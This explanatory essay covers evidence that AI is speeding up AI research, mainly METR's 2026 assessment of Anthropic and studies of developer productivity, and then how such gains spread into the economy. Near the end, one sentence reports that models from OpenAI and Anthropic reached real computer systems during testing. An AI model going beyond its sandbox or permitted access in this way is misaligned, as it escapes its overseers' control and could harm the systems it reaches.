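Long construction times only delay an acceleration, because the chips eventually arrive. Uneven automation also delays it if AI systems later learn the remaining tasks, but ends it if one essential task always needs people. Crowding lowers the speed throughout. A need for experiments that clever researchers can partly avoid (ρ = 0) also lowers the speed throughout, and it raises the return required for an acceleration, so it can prevent one that would otherwise be possible.

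If ρ is below zero and the number of chips is fixed, the acceleration must end. A limit on parallel work that rises too slowly has the same effect. But progress can remain very fast for a while after it stops accelerating. Suppose efficiency would triple every year on today's chips, but an unlimited supply of AI researchers raises the pace to the 32× ceiling at once. If ideas then get harder to find at the rate β = 0.5, the pace starts falling immediately and returns to today's level after about 21 months. By then efficiency has risen roughly a thousandfold, which would have taken more than six years at 3× a year.

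## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

These limits matter more the further automation has gone. The most direct evidence of how far it has gone comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The other evidence concerns narrower questions, such as how much code AI writes and how much time it saves on a task.

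### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its programs in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers may still have to specify, check and fix that code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the slowest step at Anthropic as Claude produces more code.

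In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure of AI's role in research. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the estimate could be wrong if they overrate Claude's role or rate the work differently from people.

Research also requires deciding what to try next. In a test reported by gentic.news, Anthropic compared its models' choice of the next step in a research session with the choice a person had made. The best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. That is a notable improvement in an ability many people expected AI to take longer to acquire, but choosing one step is much easier than choosing a research programme.

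OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

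The agents still needed a lot of help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, so agents don't explain all of the increase.

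*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the result fits OpenAI's data, in which agents do well at defined tasks but do little of the planning.

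### Timing people with and without AI

A randomized trial can measure time savings without relying on anyone's impressions. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, and the developers overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

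Those tools are now far out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer ones, and METR (2026) published the results the following February:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

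Taking 18 per cent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Neither result from late 2025 rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

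Some developers also ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR now regards the data as only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

Another approach is to look at work people have already done with AI. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave time savings of about 1.5× to 13×. These figures depend on the accuracy of the language model's estimates, and they cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, some of which they might never have done without it.

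In November 2026 METR tried a design that didn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task of speeding up a program that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×.

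This comes closer than the other studies to measuring how much research effort a better model adds, which is what matters for the feedback loop. The 1.8× gain would exceed the 15 per cent threshold of Cunningham and colleagues only if the two models were less than about four ECI points apart and all research sped up as much as this task did. The second condition is unlikely to hold, because much of AI research has no quick test of whether a change worked. A program's running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that work.

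### What researchers say about their own output

Surveys are cheap and can cover a whole job, but people find it hard to imagine how much they would have done without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about AI's effect on their speed, meaning how much faster they finish a given set of tasks, and on their value, meaning how much more useful their total work is. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, which is a large gain in speed but a small gain in value if the project hardly needed the display.

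The median respondent reported a gain of 3× in speed but only 1.4× to 2× in value, depending on how METR phrased the question. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. On a question about different dates, the median answers were 1.3× for March 2025, 2× for March 2026 and 2.5× for March 2027.

The first of those figures is open to doubt. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed people down. The trial and the survey covered different people and different work, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the survey respondents may have made the same mistake as the developers in the trial. METR's staff, who know about that mistake, reported the lowest gains in value of any group.

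METR also looked closely at seven people who had answered 10× or more to at least two of the value questions. It could find public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is unlikely to be representative, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

Anthropic's internal polls give much higher numbers. In March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median answer of about 4× with Claude Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff with access to the most capable internal model put their gain at about 12× on average, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered them on Slack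 with little thought and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's.

METR had raised similar objections earlier, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (METR, 2026). It found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be better able to judge what a whole team produces.

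### Why more code need not mean more progress

Suppose researchers spend half of their time writing code and the other half choosing ideas and interpreting results. If every idea needs a fixed amount of code, then even instant coding can at most double the number of ideas they test and the amount of code they write.

Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of reasoning to argue that a huge increase in code implies a much smaller gain in research. If a company's code output rises far more than twofold, its researchers must be writing more code per idea. They might run extra checks or test ideas that once seemed too weak to bother with. This extra code is useful, but less so per line than the code they would have written anyway.

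We can estimate this roughly by assuming that researchers can substitute code for other work. If progress rises with the square root of each, making coding nine times as productive gives nine times as much code but only three times as much progress. The true relationship could be weaker or stronger, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

The need for chips further reduces the effect on AI progress. OpenAI is cautious about its own data for similar reasons. It expects the tasks AI is worst at to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments.

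### The doubling at Anthropic

The best way around these problems is to measure the resulting models. If AI speeds up research as a whole, new models should improve faster. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, data on staff and computation, and about 15 interviews.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on which models and tests they include, as shown by the figures that Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and other commentators have collected:

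| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on releasing Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5× |
| Anthropic, on releasing Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9× |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4× |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2×, plausibly 1.3× or 3× |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discusses the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement. He says the public models alone could support a different story, in which ability jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. The newer, unreleased internal models make that story hard to defend. They finished training between July and October 2026, so outsiders could not include them.

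A company's AI could also improve faster just because the company increased its computation faster. METR saw the figures for training computation and is confident that this didn't happen. Davidson and Houlden assume that software used to account for half of AI progress. If so, and if progress from computation continued at its old rate, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast.

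That could be consistent with even the very high staff estimates. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, multiplying research labour by 12 speeds up software progress by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1. This is below 2.8, but the interval around METR's 1.9 is consistent with values from 2 to 4.6. The comparison doesn't confirm the polls, because the 12× figure applied only to people using the newest model in October.

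It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the faster growth began. People told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers rather than working alone. METR had no comparable company without AI to measure Anthropic against, so it had to infer AI's share from interviews and internal data. Most of the data others would need to check that inference are secret.

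AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are the tasks where RLVR works best. Models may therefore be improving less at ordinary work than the index suggests. METR also acknowledges that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger than it was.

The industry as a whole shows less sign of a doubling. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, and including other companies' models reduces METR's estimate to 1.4×. This may be because Anthropic was catching up with competitors, or because its unreleased models are ahead of anything on the public index. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam was sceptical based on public data, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's report weakens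 his argument as it applies to Anthropic, whose newest models he couldn't see, but doesn't answer it for OpenAI.

The doubling also doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining, because Anthropic kept adding chips throughout.

### What Anthropic said in public

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97×.

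The difference between 1.97 and 2 is many times smaller than the measurement's uncertainty. But it matters because readers could take the public wording to mean that a doubling was still some way off. It is also relevant to Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic's leaders have spoken more freely about acceleration. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. After METR's report came out, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of its conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, and promised a report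 with Anthropic's own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives his reply in full.

That concern is reasonable for methods, but publishing some useful numbers would reveal much less. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data and computation, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Outsiders could use these figures to estimate the strength of the feedback loop without knowing which discoveries drove it.

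### What researchers expect next

In August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more of the research.

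The researchers disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers know more about current systems, but they also chose to work at places that expect rapid progress. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to talk, and 10 of those came through personal contacts or recommendations.

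Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems for internal use. The most common reason was that selling such a system would help competitors. Ten mentioned that chips used to serve customers can't also run research. METR's dependence on unreleased models suggests that public data already lag behind what companies have.

Recent forecasts put automated research much closer than older ones did. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, said that if trends held, AI agents might in under a decade match human researchers on months-long projects. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, wrote in a paper that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate such projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an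 automated AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data on the work Claude leads and found that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027.

Todd's date relies on a trend of only a few months in ratings that Anthropic's own models produced. The last tasks to automate may also be much harder than the first ones. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would clearly stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in that conclusion. Better measurement may not settle the matter soon, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

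## How progress in the laboratory reaches the economy

Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as they did a year ago, but work at other companies isn't necessarily changing twice as fast. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends. Before the model can raise output at other firms, someone has to turn it into a product, and those firms have to buy it and reorganise their work. The model also has to be good at the work those firms do, which it may not be even if it's good at AI research.

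### Narrow and broad ability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability from broad ability. Narrow ability is what an AI system needs to improve algorithms, and it probably extends to other tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as much of programming and mathematics. Broad ability is what raises output in the rest of the economy, where much of the work can't be tested quickly. For example, a hospital that tries a new staffing plan may wait months to find out whether it works.

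The feedback loop in AI research needs only narrow ability. Whether broad ability also speeds up depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency improves it. Suppose every doubling of efficiency raises efficiency's own growth rate by 15 per cent but makes later gains 20 per cent less useful for broad ability, perhaps because there isn't enough data to teach a model the messier jobs. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate of broad ability by 1.15 × 0.8, or 0.92. Broad ability keeps improving, but more and more slowly, while research on algorithms speeds up.

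Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It might bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, while progress stays slow in fields where results are harder to test. But those fields could catch up suddenly if a system that can only improve algorithms discovers one that can learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples.

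### From a model to changed work

Even a model with broad abilities takes time to change the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI affects society only as fast as it spreads into use, and that this spread will stay slow even if abilities keep advancing rapidly. They call AI "normal" because they think we should treat it like other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They expect its effects to be profound but to take decades.

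They divide the path into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan illustrates them in a lecture with examples from programming:

| Stage | Example | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Research and training |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Making the model reliable and convenient |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Learning what the product is good for |
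| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changing organisations, rules and laws |

A company can now release a model to hundreds of millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment, and say people often mistake it for diffusion, which depends on how many people use the model, how long they use it and what they use it for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason step by step, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. The models already had the ability, but the product's design had limited its use. Use rose dramatically in August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing automatically between a quick answer and a reasoned one.

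Adaptation is often the slowest stage because many parties have to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also doubt that faster work always produces more value. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer arguments, each has to read more and neither is better off.

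These obstacles lie outside the model, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI could remove them by improving its own design. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, but in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. METR's findings at Anthropic make that view harder to defend, though the findings concern the first stage and we can learn little from them about the other three.

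### What factories did with electric motors

Electricity is the standard example of slow adaptation, mostly because of a paper by the economic historian Paul David (1990). New York and London had power stations by 1881. In 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Motors didn't supply half of that power until around 1920.

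A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Owners therefore stacked the factory floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed, according to History News Network. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, by Buteau, reports that many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. They kept the shafts, the belts and the building, so the work hardly changed.

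The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Machines could then stand in the order the work required, in a single-storey building, and a worker could stop one without stopping the rest. *The Productivity Paradox* dates this redesign to the 1910s and 1920s, with a surge in productivity from the 1920s. David also stressed that owners had little reason to abandon old factories that still made money, which would have delayed the gains even if engineers had perfected the motor in 1890.

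### Weak links

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains why even an extraordinary technology might not change that rate for a long time. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as a person had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer does calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculations to do. Jones calls such tasks "weak links" because they limit total output.

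Take a firm of ten people who value houses. Each valuation needs an hour of inspection and an hour of writing, so five people inspect and five write. In an eight-hour day they complete 40 valuations. Then AI speeds up the writing:

| Situation | Hours of writing each | Hours of inspection each | Valuations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Writing 10× faster, same jobs | 0.1 | 1 | 40 |
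| Writing 10× faster, most writers now inspect | 0.1 | 1 | 73 |
| Writing takes no time, everyone inspects | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Both tasks 10× faster | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400 |

The firm in the second row is like a factory with one big electric motor. It could write 400 reports a day, but it still inspects only 40 houses. Output rises when the writers learn to inspect, and after that a better writing model adds almost nothing. To increase output tenfold, the firm has to speed up both writing and inspecting tenfold.

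The same reasoning implies small gains for the whole economy. Software is about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of all economic inputs, and total output rises by 19 per cent.

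That last figure depends heavily on how easily one input can replace the other, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. In the equation used earlier for chips and researchers, with equal weights, unlimited cognitive labour raises output by 19 per cent if the elasticity is 0.2, but doubles it if the elasticity is 0.5.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in US business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. This implies that growth came mainly from using machines for more tasks. To find out which tasks firms had automated and when, they used ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic.

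In simulations where AI continues the broad historical pattern of automation, economic growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If automation instead spreads through the whole economy as fast as it did through the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that hold back output.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, largely because it expects automation to come sooner. Both sides can accept the arithmetic in the valuation firm example and still disagree about when AI will be able to inspect the house. Past automation is a poor guide to that date because earlier machines each did a few specific tasks, while AI companies are trying to build systems that can do any task.

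### How far AI had spread by 2026

Programming should be the easiest case for AI outside the laboratories, since the work can be checked and programmers like new tools. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who started using AI with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

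Much less of the gain in coding reached users. MIT Sloan reports that coding activity rose by 180 per cent, but projects rose by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew reports an even larger gap, with 741 per cent more lines of code but 20 per cent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which makes people a serious bottleneck. In the two-input equation with equal weights, that value would limit the gain from unlimited AI effort to 26 per cent. The comparison is rough, but the 30 per cent rise in releases may already be close to the most developers can achieve without changing how people test, approve and publish software.

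One company changed how it approved code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, studied 802 developers there under a "2x mandate". AI came to write about 90 per cent of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

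The company therefore kept up by letting more code skip human review, and the number of changes that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold. When people did review changes, they left more comments on AI's than on others and took about 20 per cent longer to approve them. The study shows an organisation adapting within months, but it doesn't show whether the unreviewed code was safe.

Across the economy, adoption is slower. The share of American firms that said they used AI, in response to the same US Census Bureau question, rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. At that pace, it would take more than four years for half of firms to use it. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the computation needed for a given ability would have fallen by slightly more than half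 in the same eight months. Most firms are small, though, so the Census figure probably understates the share of workers whose employers use AI.

Large firms are expanding their use of AI agents faster than smaller ones. McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 40 per cent of organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. The share of smaller organisations doing so stayed at 22 per cent. Only 37 per cent of all respondents reported any effect on operating profit. "Scaling" usually covers only part of a company. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, only 12 per cent of respondents were scaling agents in their IT departments and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

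Another survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, asked more than 5,000 executives how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Capable agents did not exist for much of the earlier period, so the answers about it are better evidence about older AI than about the systems firms are buying now.

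### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Individuals can adopt AI without waiting for their employers. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that coding agents came into use on GitHub "very quickly" in the first half of 2025. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these were curious early adopters and that the next 100 million took about a year. But few technologies gain 100 million users in their second year.

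Official statistics also miss some of the benefit. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a lease is better off, but measured economic output barely changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want for giving up AI chatbots, and the answers imply a value well above AI firms' revenue.

Agents may also need less reorganisation than motors did. A factory owner had to put up a new building, while an agent can use the programs and documents office workers already use and take instructions in ordinary language. If agents take over whole jobs instead of single tasks, a firm might not need to redesign the work around them. This is plausible for work done entirely on a computer, but less so for the house inspector's. Firms still have to decide who answers for an agent's mistakes, and the code-review study suggests that they may settle such questions quickly by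 checking less.

AI's slow economic effects so far are weak evidence about its later ones. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer "AI is continuous with past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually". The weak-link model predicts small gains for as long as some tasks need people, and much larger ones once very few do. We should therefore expect a long period of small gains whether or not rapid change follows.

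### Which problems depend on diffusion

Some problems arise only when many people or firms change what they do, so they follow the pace of diffusion. These include AI's effects on employment and tax revenue, and most court cases about automated decisions, because somebody must use a system before anybody can sue over it. For these problems, the Census figures are more informative than benchmark scores, and they suggest that much of the economy has years to prepare. Programming and other computer work may have much less time.

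Other problems can arise even when very few people use AI. Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward, because damaging one link can break the whole chain. A criminal with a model that is superhuman at programming could attack the financial system even if no bank had adopted AI. For such problems, the time to prepare is the adaptation buffer, or none if the first organisation with the ability misuses it.

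Some dangers arise before a model has any customers. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* mentions several cases in 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real computer systems during testing. Control over such models therefore has to keep pace with the most advanced ones inside the laboratories. Any public decision about how much power their owners should have must keep pace too, because a company can gain an advantage from a model it never sells.

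Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, individual firms could still change abruptly. The best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year. If that trend holds, a firm that waits five years to adopt AI could start with a system that scores 70 points higher than today's best, nearly three times the gap between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5. The firm's employees would have five more years to prepare, but they might then face most of the change at once.

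## Why the speed of change matters as well as its direction

A firm may end up with the same jobs and output whether it adopts AI all at once or over ten years, but the sudden change is harder on its workers. Sociologists and historians were debating the effects of rapid change long before AI existed, and economists have since modeled when slowing a change down is worthwhile.

### Cultural lag

A new technology changes the conditions that existing laws and customs suit, so those laws and customs need to adjust. The American sociologist William Ogburn named the delay "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922). *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* defines a cultural lag as the time between an innovation and that adjustment.

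Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. In a small workshop, the owner worked beside a few men with simple tools. An injured man could win damages only by proving in court that the owner was at fault, and he usually lost if a fellow worker had caused the accident or if he had known the risk when he took the job. Powered machinery spread through American industry after about 1870, and injuries multiplied. The person at fault, if there was one, was now often a fellow worker the injured man didn't know. Most states did not begin to compensate workers without proof of fault until the 1910s. For about forty years, injured workers and their families bore most of the cost.

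The biographical article *William Fielding Ogburn* describes Ogburn's view that adjustment is rarely instant and that new lags appear as old ones end. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* mentions a later essay in which he gave examples of lags that accumulate when technology changes rapidly. If each adjustment takes ten years, a society that faces a major change every ten years has one adjustment under way at a time, but with a change every two years, it has five.

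The theory has had critics from the start. The psychologist Floyd Allport, who reviewed Ogburn's book in 1924 in *Social Change*, thought it loose and metaphorical to call culture a cause. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the whole hypothesis as unscientific. Her objections include its assumption that the parts of a culture normally fit together, its belief in progress, its vague terms and its selective use of cases.

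The accident laws illustrate some of these problems. Calling the old law "late" assumes that the law should have been moving toward compensation, which employers who saved money under the old rules would have disputed. The length of the lag also depended on politics as well as machines, since countries with similar machines changed their laws decades apart. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, while New York's highest court struck down that state's first compulsory compensation law in 1911.

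Despite these objections, if someone names a particular rule and the harm it was meant to prevent, we can still measure the delay between when the rule stopped preventing that harm and when a better one took effect. That delay isn't fixed, and people who benefit from the old rule may try to lengthen it.

### Polanyi and the enclosures

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the rate of a change can matter as much as its direction. His example was the enclosures in England under the Tudors and early Stuarts. Landowners fenced off common land and turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture, which needed far fewer workers. From 1489 the Crown passed laws against this and sent commissions to enforce them. The enclosures went ahead anyway, and many later historians concluded that the Crown's policy was futile.

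Polanyi thought the Crown's resistance to the enclosures should be judged by how much it slowed them. People who lost their land could eventually find other work, for example in the growing woollen industry, but that took time. If the Crown slowed the enclosures enough for new work to appear, it prevented a great deal of misery even though it never stopped them. Whether people could adjust depended on how fast they lost their old living compared with how fast they could find a new one.

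It is hard to show that the Crown's policy had this effect, because nobody can observe an England in which the Crown did nothing. The local officials who were supposed to enforce the laws were often landowners themselves, and a slump in the cloth trade in the 1550s also made sheep less attractive. Slower enclosure may also have delayed gains in farming that would have helped other people. Polanyi's general point doesn't depend on how well the Tudors governed, but his example is weak evidence that governments can slow a profitable change.

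### Rate multiplied by delay

A simple calculation shows how speed and delay combine. Suppose a process always responds to the technology as it was D years ago, and the technology improves by a factor of g each year. The gap between them is:

gap = g^D, or log(gap) = D × log(g)

On a logarithmic scale, the gap between algorithmic progress and a process that responds to it is the rate of progress multiplied by the delay. If the process takes three years to respond, algorithmic efficiency grows 27-fold in the meantime at 3× a year and 1,000-fold at 10× a year. To keep the gap at 27-fold at the faster rate, the process would have to respond in about 17 months.

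If society adjusts to AI progress after a fixed delay, steady exponential progress keeps the gap between them constant on a logarithmic scale. If the growth rate rises, the gap widens.

Many institutions do worse than this because they finish one response before starting the next. If a legislature takes three years to write a rule and then immediately starts on its replacement, the rule in force is based on technology three to six years old. At 3× a year, the gap grows from 27-fold to 729-fold before each replacement takes effect.

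These numbers sound alarming partly because of what they measure. The same delay looks very different with other measures of change:

| What changes | Recent or assumed rate | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, lower rate | 3× a year | 3× | 27× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, higher rate | 10× a year | 10× | 1,000× |
| Best ECI score | 14 points a year | 14 points | 42 points |
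| Share of US firms using AI | 6 percentage points a year | 6 points | 18 points |

A 1,000-fold gain in efficiency doesn't make unemployment or fraud 1,000 times worse, and it may barely affect most work if it mainly improves what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow ability.

A delay in updating a rule or skill does harm only where the old one stops working. A law against fraud applies whether a person or a program wrote the fraudulent letter, so it may need no change. A rule that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation is much more likely to stop working, because better algorithms let developers train increasingly capable models below that threshold.

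Skills can also become obsolete suddenly. Suppose a job stays safe until the best model scores 200 on the ECI, the best score today is 166, and retraining takes two years. At 14 points a year, AI reaches 200 in about 29 months, and a worker who starts retraining now finishes about five months before her job disappears. At 28 points a year, AI reaches 200 in less than 15 months, and she loses her job more than nine months before she finishes. In practice, no one knows the threshold in advance, so she might not start retraining until her job is already disappearing.

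### Taxing a change to slow it down

Even a change that eventually makes everyone richer may be worth slowing. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models an economy as a set of islands, each representing a kind of job. A machine arrives that can do the work on some islands, and it gets cheaper over time. The workers there are no different from anyone else, but they have no insurance against the shock and can move to other islands only gradually. The government can't target payments at them.

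Competition pushes the wage on a disrupted island down to the cost of using the machine. If the original wage is 1:

wage = (1 + tax rate) ÷ productivity of the machine

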